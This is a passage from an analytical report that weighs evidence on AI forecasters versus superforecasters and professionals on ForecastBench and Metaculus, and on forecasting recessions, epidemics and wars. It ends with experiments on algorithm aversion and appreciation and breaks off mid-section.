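The claim that AI has caught up with superforecasters comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several language models and has another model weigh their reasoning. Its p-value was 0.41, meaning that if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least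 as large as the one observed 41% of the time. Two entries from xAI had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and one from Google DeepMind had a p-value of 0.14. A forecaster slightly less accurate than the superforecasters could easily get similar p-values, so these results don't prove that the systems are equally accurate.

In a preliminary table, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on dataset questions. This is unsurprising, since looking up a lot of data and working out base rates helps in answering these questions. The institute considered the market questions more important because they more often require judgement about one-off events. Cassi was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on those as well.

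The published scores understate how quickly AI systems caught up with superforecasters. In April 2026 Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, reported in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that superforecasters led the best AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August they trailed Cassi by 75.6 to 76.6, although their forecasts hadn't changed. Dominus traced the fall in their score to a harder pool of questions, which had lowered every published score. The market price is a steadier benchmark. In April the due-date price would have scored about 76.3, slightly more than the best AI system. In August it would have scored about 72.3, more than four points below Cassi.

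Bridgewater had reported a tie earlier, in November 2025. Alur and colleagues reported a Brier score of 0.108 for their system on the superforecasters' 2024 questions, against 0.111 for the superforecasters. *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level* describes it as the first verified AI system to match them on ForecastBench. However, this was a backtest, so the system answered after the events had happened. Its designers tried to keep later news out of its searches, but a single article that slips through can reveal an answer. Live contests avoid this problem because the outcomes aren't yet known. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's contests, urges caution about parity claims based on backtests.

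The Forecasting Research Institute promised a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026. Harford wrote that the institute was gathering more human forecasts, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

### FutureEval and the Metaculus Cup

The forecasting website Metaculus avoids this problem by collecting new human forecasts for its contests between people and machines. In *FutureEval*, it compares ten professionals, chosen for their records on the site, with the ten best AI forecasters, or bots. It picks the bots by their results on questions the professionals don't answer, so a bot can't join the team through lucky answers to the questions used in the comparison. The professionals have three days for each question and can read each other's forecasts and comments. The bots answer in the last hour and a half, without seeing what the professionals said.

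On a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. If the bots gave probability b to what actually happened and the professionals gave h, the bots score

100 × ln(b/h)

A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The third column of the table expresses each average as a single forecast, the probability the bots would have given to the actual outcome if the professionals had given it 50%.

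| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' forecast if professionals said 50% | Clear win for professionals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% | yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% | no |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% | yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 40.9% | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% | no |

The bots made no visible progress against the professionals for a year, and then most of the gap disappeared. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for the difference in average score in the spring season, based on 99 questions. The professionals may therefore still have been nearly five points better, but a gap as large as the one in 2025 is very unlikely. The professionals outscored the bots on 64% of the questions, but the average scores were close because many of the bots' wins were by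 larger margins.

The summer figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. The p-value for the remaining gap was 0.935, which implies a margin of error of about six points either way. The improvement since spring could also easily be due to chance.

Individual professionals did better than the tie between teams suggests. Nine of the ten finished ahead of every bot in spring, and four of the ten did so in summer. Individual results matter to a ministry that buys one system instead of running ten. In spring, the top bot scored −4.51 against the professional team, and the leading bots' scores were too close to show which was best. Adding bots indiscriminately doesn't help either, as a team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.08, far worse than a team of the ten best.

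The Metaculus Cup is a looser contest that people and bots can both enter. A bot from the forecasting company Preseen came third in spring 2026. On 20 August, with the summer cup still running, a bot called laertes led with 661 points, ahead of two people with 621 and 588, and bots held five of the top ten places (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). De Neufville works with Preseen but compares such results to exhibition matches. The Economist reported in September that AI was beating some of the best human forecasters. Alexander cites its article on the cup for the stronger claim that AI now equals or beats top human performance on ordinary forecasting questions.

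The cup results don't support so strong a conclusion. A forecaster can gain a lead of roughly 40 points on a single question by giving 90% to the outcome that occurs when a rival gives it 60%. The rankings also reward answering more questions. In the spring cup, a general-purpose Claude model entered by Metaculus came 33rd out of 1,130, in the top 3%, but it was also 33rd among the 54 entrants who had forecast more than three quarters of the questions, in the bottom half of that group. Most of the people it beat had not answered many questions. The bots at the top also had to beat the people who had, so their places mean more, but a couple of high finishes are still a small sample. The fall cup does not end until 1 January 2027.

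### Superforecasters from 2024

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticised the ForecastBench result about a week after it appeared. Its main complaint is that ForecastBench compares AI systems that improve every few months with human forecasts last collected in July 2024. The human forecasters also worked largely alone and hardly revised their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss a question and keep updating. Good Judgment points to randomised trials from Tetlock's research in which teams consistently beat individuals.

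The company has an obvious commercial interest, but its complaint is fair. The Forecasting Research Institute itself warns that its adjustment for difficulty becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age. FutureEval avoids most of this problem because its professionals are forecasting now, on the same questions as the bots, and can discuss them. In July, Good Judgment could still cite Metaculus's professionals as leading AI "by a large margin" in every contest, but the margin was 1.25 points in the spring result that Metaculus published in September.

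A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* objected that ForecastBench is unfair to AI systems because it compares one system with the median of a crowd, which usually beats most of the crowd's members. This was a good point about single language models, but it has less force for Cassi, which is itself an ensemble of models.

Good Judgment's complaint about the questions is harder to answer. One market question asked whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, and another whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A sports database or a temperature series gives anyone a good start on those, but decision-makers usually pay for help with new situations that have little data. FutureEval's questions include how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and what petrol would cost in April, and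 they all resolve within months. Good Judgment proposes a contest with questions from real officials and companies, longer horizons and continual updating, but nobody seems to have run one. It also says language models haven't equalled superforecasters in its own client work, though it admits the sample is small.

### The market price

Forecasters who can see an accurate market price may score well without knowing anything about the question. Dominus calculated that repeating the price shown with each ForecastBench market question would score about 70.9. Of the 527 forecasters tested, 442 scored significantly worse than that. ForecastBench's own baseline models, which lack the research tools of the leading systems, scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than answering 50% every time. With the price they scored 68.1, still below the score for repeating it.

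Good Judgment suspects that the leading systems are also copying prices, noting that the forecasts of GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. But copying can't explain Cassi's score of 76.6, which is 5.7 points above the copier's. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and one of them wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right. They scored 4.7 points above the copier.

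It is less certain that Cassi and the superforecasters beat the price. Each result looks significant alone, with p-values of 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters. But Dominus estimates that, among so many entries, about two would look this good by luck, and exactly two did. Dominus argues that these two should still be tested separately because other people had singled them out in advance. That argument works for the superforecasters, whose reputation comes from earlier tournaments, but it is weak for Cassi, because the Forecasting Research Institute singled it out for being at the top of the same leaderboard.

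The shared price also makes a tie less informative. If two forecasters both start from a price of 36% and adjust it by a few points, their scores will be close even if one has much better judgement. A ministry asking about an obscure border dispute may have no market to consult, and the result doesn't show how Cassi and the superforecasters would compare on such a question.

In July 2026 the Financial Times tested an AI system on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions, for which there are large and busy markets. According to Good Judgment, the newspaper backtested the system on decisions from November 2024 onwards, and it only matched the market. The system's explanation for one forecast was that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Good Judgment also reports that superforecasters have beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, at which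 the Fed cut rates, they put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system dipped below 90%.

However, forecasting 100% is a risky way to win. Compared with a forecast of 92%, it lowers the squared error by 0.0064 if the event happens and raises it by about 0.15 if it doesn't. The superforecasters would need 24 successes to make up for one failure. One meeting isn't enough to tell whether their certainty was justified.

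Bridgewater's results suggest that an AI forecaster can be useful even when it is less accurate than a market. Its system was less accurate than the market price on heavily traded questions, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the price alone. The system's forecasts must have reflected some information that the traders had missed or weighed less well. For an official with both numbers, the sensible course is to start from the price and adjust it somewhat toward the AI forecast.

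### Irreducible error

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think much of the error in such forecasts is irreducible, as it would be if an election were a coin toss, and that trained people are already close to the limit of possible accuracy.

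The results so far fit the prediction. The bots' scores in FutureEval rose quickly until they matched the professionals' and then hardly changed, as they would if both groups had reached a ceiling. But the bots could also be about to overtake the professionals, and a change between two seasons is too noisy to distinguish the two possibilities. A clear and repeated win by the bots over a new team of professionals on political questions would be strong evidence against the prediction. Several more years of ties, while language models kept improving at other tasks, would be good evidence for it.

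The evidence fits their explanation less well than it fits their prediction. How much error is irreducible depends on what the forecaster knows. An election that is a coin toss to someone reading the newspapers may be fairly predictable to someone with good private polling. On ForecastBench's market questions, ten more days of news and trading cut the market's average squared error by about 9%, from 0.084 to 0.077, though the improvement came partly from waiting. Bridgewater's combined forecast is better evidence because it improved on the market price without waiting, so at least some of the market's error was avoidable.

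None of this shows how much forecasting error is still avoidable. Nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day six months ahead, yet six-day forecasts are far better than they were in 1990. Geopolitics may have a similar limit, and the best forecasters might be close to it or far from it. AI's most likely advantage is thoroughness. De Neufville thinks a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take a skilled person a week, and says Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question. If people miss things mainly because they run out of time, machines should eventually forecast better than people.

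People can gain this advantage by using AI themselves. De Neufville says that top human forecasters already use it to find information and check their analysis. Contests between people and AI are therefore becoming contests between AI working alone and AI directed by a person. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction allows people simple tools, but a professional who consults a strong AI forecaster is using far more than that.

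Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right and AI only matches expert forecasters, institutions can still get many more forecasts by using it. Alexander estimates that a forecast from a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks, while an AI forecast costs a few dollars and takes a few minutes. A ministry that could once commission only a handful of good forecasts a year can now get one for every country every day.

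Direct evidence on political forecasting is slowly accumulating. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes forecasts from three AI companies alongside those of experts and the Metaculus community. But the experts forecast only six events, far too few to distinguish skill from luck.

The contests provide still less evidence about rare crises. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so the crowd already considers them nearly settled. Suppose one question in a round of 500 concerns a war that almost nobody expects, and the war happens. A forecaster who gave it a 30% chance has a squared error of 0.49, and one who gave it 2% has a squared error of 0.96. That difference is large on the question that matters most, but averaged over the round it is less than 0.001. The confidence interval for Cassi's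 score against the market is about 0.035 wide, so the leaderboard could not detect the difference. A ministry that chose the top-ranked forecaster could end up with the one that gave the war a 2% chance.

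## How models and experts have done on crashes, epidemics and wars

Contests such as ForecastBench contain too few crises to show who forecasts them best. Economists, epidemiologists and conflict researchers have scored forecasts in their own fields, but they have seldom tested people and machines on the same events. In all three fields, a forecaster can do well most of the time by predicting that things will go on as they are. A good average score can therefore hide a failure to predict turning points, when a warning is most valuable.

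### Recessions and financial crises

Economists almost never predict recessions. In *How Accurate Are Private Sector Forecasts?* (2001), Prakash Loungani of the International Monetary Fund compared growth forecasts with what happened in 63 countries. The average forecast made a year ahead predicted only two of the 60 recessions in the 1990s.

*How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) extended the count to 153 recessions between 1992 and 2014. Private forecasters had predicted five of them by April of the year before. They usually cut their forecasts as a recession approached, but nowhere near enough until the recession year was almost over. Official forecasts were almost identical to private ones. Forecasters also missed strong booms, so they seem slow to respond to news in general, not just too optimistic.

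These figures make economists look somewhat worse than they are, because economists usually publish a single number for growth instead of a probability of recession. Suppose an economist sees a 30% chance that the economy will shrink by 2% and a 70% chance that it will grow by 3%. The published forecast would be the average, growth of 1.5%, which counts as a missed recession if the economy shrinks. Publishing the 30% chance would have given a useful warning.

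Statistical models have had some success with a related event, the financial crisis, in which many banks fail or need rescuing. In *Predictable Financial Crises* (2022), Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues studied crises worldwide since the Second World War. When both credit and asset prices had grown rapidly over the previous three years, the chance of a crisis starting in the next three years was about 40%, compared with about 7% in normal times. Most of these warnings would be false alarms, but a 40% chance is easily high enough to justify making banks hold more capital.

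In *Credit Growth, the Yield Curve and Financial Crisis Prediction* (2020), Bluwstein, Buckmann and colleagues, mostly at the Bank of England, tested machine-learning models on data from 17 countries from 1870 to 2016. Most of the models beat logistic regression, a simpler and standard statistical method, at predicting crises that had not been used to fit them. The most useful inputs were credit growth and the yield curve, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates.

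None of this shows that models beat economists at foreseeing crises. The economists Loungani studied were forecasting growth, before the event. Researchers built the crisis models later, when they already knew that credit had mattered in 2008. A fair test would need economists to give probabilities for the same crises.

Tests of language models have a worse hindsight problem. In *Artificial Intelligence and Inflation Forecasts*, Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici (2023) asked Google's PaLM model to forecast US inflation for 2019 to 2023, which includes the post-pandemic surge. Its forecasts had smaller errors than the Survey of Professional Forecasters in most years, but its training data may have included the actual figures. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) found in *The Memorization Problem* that language models can recall exact economic figures from their training period, and that telling them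 to ignore this data doesn't stop them from using it. So far, no AI forecaster seems to have a published record of live forecasts that covers a major recession.

### COVID-19

Live forecasts of epidemics are much better documented. From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly predictions from more than 90 research groups. In *Evaluation of Individual and Ensemble Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality in the United States*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) compared 27 of the models with a baseline that assumed weekly deaths would stay about the same. A third of the models failed to beat it.

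The Hub's combined forecast was the most consistently accurate. For most of the period it was the median of the models' forecasts, which a few extreme forecasts have little effect on. If five models predict 70, 90, 105, 140 and 400 deaths, the median is 105, and it would still be 105 if the last model had predicted 4,000. Few single models matched the combined forecast every week, because a model that was good in one state or month was often poor in the next.

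Taking the median forecast doesn't help when most of the models are wrong in the same direction, as happened during the COVID-19 surges. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) covers about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases, up to four weeks ahead. Each forecast included a range that should have contained the true number 95% of the time. As the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves grew, the ranges contained it less than half the time. A hospital manager who planned for the top of the range would usually have felt safe, but would have been unprepared when beds were most needed.

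Deaths are easier to forecast than cases because they come later. Most of the people who will die of COVID-19 in the next two weeks have already caught it, so a model can estimate deaths from recent cases. Forecasting cases requires predicting how people will behave and whether a new variant will spread.

*Comparing Human and Model-Based Forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (2022), by Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, compared forecasts from researchers and volunteers with those from a combination of models during the winter of 2020–21. Two weeks ahead, the human crowd's error score was 11% lower than the models' for cases but 26% higher for deaths. People were overconfident, but they could take account of an announced lockdown before it affected the data, which may be why they did better on cases.

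AI systems can now write epidemic models. *An AI System to Help Scientists Write Expert-Level Empirical Software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that uses a language model to write a forecasting program, scores it on past data and keeps modifying the most promising versions. The system produced 14 models that forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions better than the official US ensemble did.

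The official groups, however, had made their forecasts live, while Google tested its programs on the 2024–25 season after it had ended. By that season the virus had been circulating for about five years, and there was plenty of data to learn from. The result is good evidence that AI can improve routine epidemic forecasts, but much weaker evidence about the first months of a new disease, when there would be almost no past data on which to score the programs.

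### Wars already under way

The best-known public system for forecasting war is VIEWS, the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System, developed by the Peace Research Institute Oslo and Uppsala University. Every month it forecasts deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead, using past violence and data on the economy, climate, geography and political institutions. According to ReliefWeb's *AI model warns of deadliest conflict zones in 2026* (2025), VIEWS correctly identified seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six of the ten in 2023.

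This is less impressive than it sounds, because wars tend to last. Someone who listed the previous year's ten deadliest countries would also get several right, and PRIO's announcement doesn't include that comparison. The forecasts can also change quickly. Late in 2025, the predicted death toll in Sudan for 2026 more than doubled within a month, to 4,300, still well below the roughly 7,200 deaths already recorded there in 2025.

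In *The Currents of Conflict*, Von der Maase (2025) reviewed why violence persists. Fighting leaves behind weapons, veterans, grievances and people who profit from disorder, and it can raise the risk of more conflict for as long as 25 years. He then used only records of earlier deaths to forecast which roughly 50-kilometre squares of Africa would see conflict in each month from 2015 to 2017. Over the three years, only VIEWS's best combination of models did better. It did only slightly better despite using hundreds more inputs, and his forecasts were more accurate than its forecasts in the first three months.

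*Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) reports a similar result for HydraNet, a neural network that also uses only past conflict. HydraNet was better than the 2020 version of VIEWS at ranking dangerous places above safe ones. Both systems clearly beat a no-change forecast on most measures, but that forecast remained competitive on the Brier score because violence is so rare that cautious forecasts score well.

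A model that relies on past violence can end up predicting a repeat of the previous year. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) gives an example from the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023, where the VIEWS forecast looked like a blurred copy of the previous year's deaths. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in 19 map squares, but only seven squares had that many. A rival model called ShapeFinder predicted eight such squares. This is a single example from a paper that presents ShapeFinder, and it doesn't show how common the problem is.

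### The VIEWS Prediction Challenge

In 2023 the VIEWS researchers invited others to compete with them. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) describes 24 entries from 13 teams. The teams forecast monthly deaths in conflicts involving a state, either by country or by grid square about 55 kilometres wide. They made live forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025, using data up to April 2024, and test forecasts for each year from 2018 to 2023.

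Each entry gave probabilities for a range of possible death tolls, because an average can hide the risk of a massacre. A forecast with a 99% chance of no deaths and a 1% chance of 120 has an average of 1.2 deaths, the same as a forecast with a 40% chance of no deaths and a 60% chance of two.

The main measure was the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to quantities. For every number x, it takes the forecast probability that deaths will be no higher than x, subtracts 1 if that was true or 0 if not, and squares the result. It then adds up the squares. Lower scores are better. If a forecast names a single number with certainty, the score is how many deaths it was off by. If a forecaster gives a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 101, the score is about 1 when nobody dies and about 82 when 101 people do.

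The organisers also scored some very simple rules. The table shows their average scores by country.

| Rule | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deaths anywhere | 24.1 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 87.3 | 121.0 | 53.5 |
| The latest month's deaths continue | 20.2 | 9.5 | 23.7 | 85.6 | 131.0 | 679.0 |
| Any of the country's last 12 months could recur | 14.5 | 9.2 | 21.3 | 76.9 | 124.0 | 50.4 |
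| Any month from any country in the last 20 years could recur | 23.6 | 22.5 | 31.4 | 86.6 | 120.3 | 52.7 |

The third rule, which the organisers call "conflictology", forecasts from recent history. It was the best in every year except 2022, when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. That year it did worse than predicting peace everywhere, because recent history can mislead when a war changes.

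The same thing can happen when a war ends. The second rule's score of 679 for 2023 almost certainly reflects the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region. The data ended in October 2022, during some of the worst fighting, and the two sides signed a ceasefire in early November. The rule still used October's death toll as its forecast for every month of 2023.

Complex models have struggled to beat such rules. In the previous VIEWS competition, most models did worse on common measures than a forecast of no change, according to Hegre and colleagues. PRIO reported in February 2025, partway through the live year of the new challenge, that conflictology was leading both the country and the local rankings. If a country has had no deaths in the past year, conflictology puts the chance of any deaths next month at zero. Some competing entries had a similar limitation. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) noted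 in the challenge's preprint that one team's model was "unable to predict the outbreak of conflicts" because of how it was built.

The best evidence for more complex models comes from *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025). Its system first estimates the chance that anyone will die in a given square, then how many people will. In the test years it beat the simple rules with few exceptions, and it later ranked first among the teams' local forecasts for the live year. Its advantage varied a lot, however. Compared with predicting no deaths anywhere, its main version reduced the error by 10 to 12% in 2018, 2019 and 2020, but by only 1.6% in 2021 and 0.9% in 2022. On average, the error from predicting no deaths was about eight times as large in those last two years as in the three before, and the model's error rose by about the same amount.

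This calculation slightly understates the model's quality, because a few enormous death tolls dominate the scores. Across the six years, the correlation between the model's score and the number of people killed was 0.99998, so a year's score mostly reflects how deadly the year was. Mittermaier and colleagues also ran simulations suggesting that small differences in score can reflect sizeable differences in quality, and their models clearly beat the simple rules in countries that had some violence. But they acknowledge that the models are better at predicting where people will die than when. Many people died in one square in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, where the model had put the chance of any deaths below 1%.

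### New wars in peaceful countries

A forecast of an existing war's death toll is of little use to a foreign ministry deciding whether to evacuate families from a country that has been at peace for twenty years. *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (Mueller and Rauh, 2022) deals with predicting new conflicts in peaceful countries. A model has few examples of these to learn from and no recent violence to go on, but they are also the cases in which prevention could achieve the most.

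Mueller and Rauh use news topics to forecast conflict, a method that Mueller and colleagues later developed into a public forecast. One version of that forecast uses only news, and the other also uses the history of violence. The second version reacts less to changes in the news because it gives so much weight to history, so a ministry watching a peaceful country might reasonably check both.

The ministry should also check what counts as conflict in the model. One public forecast gives the probability of at least one battle-related death. Another uses a threshold of 0.5 deaths per million inhabitants, or ten deaths in a country of 20 million. A 30% chance of crossing either threshold is far less serious than a 30% chance of civil war. An official who confused the two might evacuate an embassy over a border skirmish and then blame the model for the mistake.

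Researchers have good evidence that changes in commodity prices can drive conflict, but Mueller and colleagues note that these changes add little to forecasts of when conflict will break out. Many countries suffer a fall in export prices without going to war. The public forecasts go back to 2010, but the researchers who make them only began publishing in July 2021. They produced the earlier forecasts afterwards, using only data from before each forecast date. That kept later data out of the model, but the researchers already knew which wars had happened when they designed it.

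### Language models on conflict

Published tests of whether language models can forecast war are discouraging, though they used old models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?*, Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 and Llama 2 to forecast whether the next month would bring escalation, de-escalation, stable conflict or peace in five countries between 2020 and 2024. GPT-4 was right about Sudan 75% of the time without any recent information. But its scores could only have come from giving the same answer every month, so it missed every change, including the outbreak of civil war in April 2023.

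Giving GPT-4 recent news and death counts cut its average error in forecasting monthly deaths from 218 to 94 in Israel and from 176 to 97 in Iran. In Somalia the error rose from 326 to 363, and in Sudan it hardly changed.

Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, ran a larger test covering 22 countries. The task was to predict whether deaths in the next 30 days would be more than 30% above their recent level, which happened in 132 of 660 cases. The test compared LLMs with a logistic regression that used eleven facts about recent violence but not the country's name. Nemkova scored the forecasts with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only if a forecaster catches most escalations without raising many false alarms.

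| Forecaster | F1 from the country's name and the date | F1 with recent conflict data |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict escalation | 0.333 | – |
| Logistic regression | – | 0.402 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.374 | 0.252 |
| GPT-4o | 0.333 | 0.168 |

The language models' predictions seem to have followed countries' reputations. In seven countries whose conflicts get little English-language coverage, such as Myanmar and South Sudan, Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases, but it happened in 53. In Israel, Iran, Belarus and Poland, GPT-4o never predicted escalation, so it missed all five that occurred, including the one in Israel in October 2023. The regression predicted all five but also produced about 17 false alarms in 120 cases.

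The regression wasn't a good forecaster either. Over all 660 cases, it caught about 78 of the 132 escalations and raised about 178 false alarms, so roughly seven in ten of its alarms were wrong. The comparison in the first column also favors the regression, which had recent data that the language models lacked. But giving the language models a three-month trend in conflict events made their overall scores worse.

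These results are a good reason not to treat a chatbot's impression of a country as a forecast. They are much weaker evidence about the best AI forecasters of late 2026, which use newer models, search the news and combine several attempts. Those systems have done well in general forecasting contests, but nobody seems to have published a test of them on a large set of new wars.

### Models and people in the crises themselves

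No published study seems to compare VIEWS or a similar model with country experts forecasting the same conflicts. Conflict researchers compare models with one another and with simple rules, so a minister can't tell from their results whether to believe the model or the embassy. It would be easy to start such a study by having desk officers write down a probability of conflict for each country every month and scoring their forecasts alongside the model's. It would take years to produce an answer about new wars because they are so rare.

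The strongest evidence of a model beating people during a crisis comes from Germany and Poland, where models forecast COVID-19 deaths better than a crowd of human forecasters in the winter of 2020–21. In the same countries and months, the crowd was better at forecasting cases, which give earlier warning than deaths. Google's epidemic models beat an official ensemble made up largely of other models in a fairly ordinary season. In finance, simple measures of credit and asset prices have identified periods of high risk, while economists have missed nearly every recession, but these are different forecasting tasks. For wars, models have shown skill mainly where fighting was already under way.

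## Experiments on when people discount or follow a machine forecast

A minister who can't tell from past records whether the model or the embassy forecasts new wars better still has to decide how far to trust each. Psychologists and economists have run many experiments on this kind of decision. Some found that people abandon a model after watching it outperform them. Others found that people trust advice more when they think an algorithm produced it. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers asked participants different questions.

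### Choosing a forecaster and taking advice

In a choice experiment, participants decide whether a person's forecasts or a model's will determine their pay. In an advice experiment, participants make a forecast, see someone else's and can then revise their own. Researchers measure how far they move:

weight on advice = (final forecast − first forecast) / (advice − first forecast)

Suppose someone guesses that a man weighs 143 pounds, receives advice of 163 and changes the guess to 152. The guess moved 9 pounds of the 20-pound gap, so the person gave the advice a weight of 45%. That weight would be 0% if they had ignored the advice and 100% if they had adopted it.

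If the foreign ministry staff gave the model's 30% forecast a weight of 45%, their estimate would rise from 5% to about 16%. They would need to give it a weight of at least 20% to reach the 10% threshold for sending the families home.

The two designs can lead to opposite conclusions about the same person. Suppose a desk officer gives a model's advice a weight of 45% and a colleague's advice a weight of 30%. In an advice experiment, this would count as algorithm appreciation, which means giving a forecast more weight because a machine made it. But the officer gives her own first forecast more weight than the model's, so she would probably pick her own if she had to choose between them. In a choice experiment, that would count as algorithm aversion, although her opinion of the model hasn't changed.

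### Seeing a model make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) popularised the term in its title with five choice experiments. In the first, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school. Their task was to forecast each student's percentile rank in the class from eight facts, such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model used the same facts. Some participants first saw how 15 of their own practice forecasts had turned out, some saw 15 of the model's, some saw both and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual rank.

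Participants would have earned $1.78 on average using the model's forecasts and $1.38 using their own. But people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose the model than people who hadn't. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of practice forecasts saw the model do better, yet this group was still among the least likely to choose it. Seeing their own larger errors did not make people noticeably less likely to choose their own forecasts.

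Dietvorst and colleagues got the same result when people ranked American states by their number of airline passengers, even though the model's errors were about half as large as the participants' errors. The effect was smaller among participants who had seen the model outperform a person. In one of the four studies that tested this, the effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

Participants who had expected a sophisticated model had good reason to lose some confidence in it. Its forecasts of the business students missed by about 22 percentiles on average, and answering 50 every time would have missed by about 25 if the students were spread evenly over the class. But it was a mistake to prefer the human forecasts, which missed by about 27. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model was 3.0 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.5 among those who had seen the model's,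 who were roughly as confident in themselves as in the model. Most people who were equally confident in both chose the human.

People may also care less about each additional unit of error. Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), reviewed in Antoniou's *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (2025), argue that this leads people to prefer a riskier human forecaster. Suppose a model always misses by 5 points, while a person is exactly right half the time and misses by 12 the other half. The person's average error is larger, at 6. But if an error feels only as bad as its square root, the model's errors feel like 2.2 on average and the person's like 1.7, so the person seems better. Squaring the errors, as the Brier score does, gives an average of 25 for the model and 72 for the person. An official hoping for an exactly right forecast may therefore choose the forecaster who ranks lower under a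 scoring rule.

### The same advice with different labels

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave participants identical advice, labelled as coming from either people or an algorithm. Both labels were truthful because the advice was an average of many people's estimates.

| Task | Weight on advice from an algorithm | Weight on the same advice from people |
|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 45% | 30% |
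| Forecast songs' places in the music chart | 37% | 21% |
| Forecast how attractive one stranger would find another | 38% | 26% |

Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers, many of them specialists in judgement and decision-making, to predict the result of the attraction task. On average, the researchers expected people to give the algorithm's advice less weight than the human advice.

Even the participants who trusted the algorithm more gave it too little weight. The advice in the photograph task was 163 pounds, the average of 415 people's guesses, and the man weighed 164. Someone who understood how good such averages are would have moved much more than 45% of the way toward it. These participants showed algorithm appreciation relative to how they treated human advice, but algorithm aversion relative to what the advice was worth. A ministry could have the same problem if its staff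 respected the model more than each other but still barely changed their forecasts in response to it.

The result also depends on whether the alternative to the algorithm is another person's forecast or the participant's own. When participants could choose an adviser for the photograph task, 39 of 52 chose the algorithm over another participant. In a different experiment, the preference for the algorithm was weaker when the alternative was the participant's own estimate. Logg and colleagues point out that in the 2015 experiments, too, people who had not seen anyone's results chose the model more often than the human. The findings of the two papers are therefore consistent for people who have not yet seen the model make a mistake.

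National security professionals who regularly made forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. The reason may have been overconfidence more than distrust of algorithms, since people who give too little weight to all advice will also give too little weight to a machine's.

Whether feedback turns people against models can also depend on the design of the experiment. In earlier studies, feedback on outcomes made people favour human forecasts when they forecast from a list of facts, such as test scores, but favour the algorithm when they extended a series of past values, such as monthly sales. Harvey and De Baets (2024), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, noticed that the studies with lists had asked people to choose a forecaster, while the studies with series had given them advice.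 When they ran a choice experiment with series, the difference between the two kinds of task disappeared.

### Expert human rivals

The human advisers in those experiments were ordinary participants, whereas a ministry weighs its model's forecasts against those of experts. For a more realistic comparison, Stradi and Verdickt (2024), in *Man vs. Machine*, asked 1,800 American investors what they expected the S&P 500 share index to return over the next year. Everyone then read the same forecast of 5%, based on a real report by the investment bank Goldman Sachs. A third of the investors read that the bank's analysts had made the forecast, a third that the analysts had used AI, and a third that an AI model had made it.

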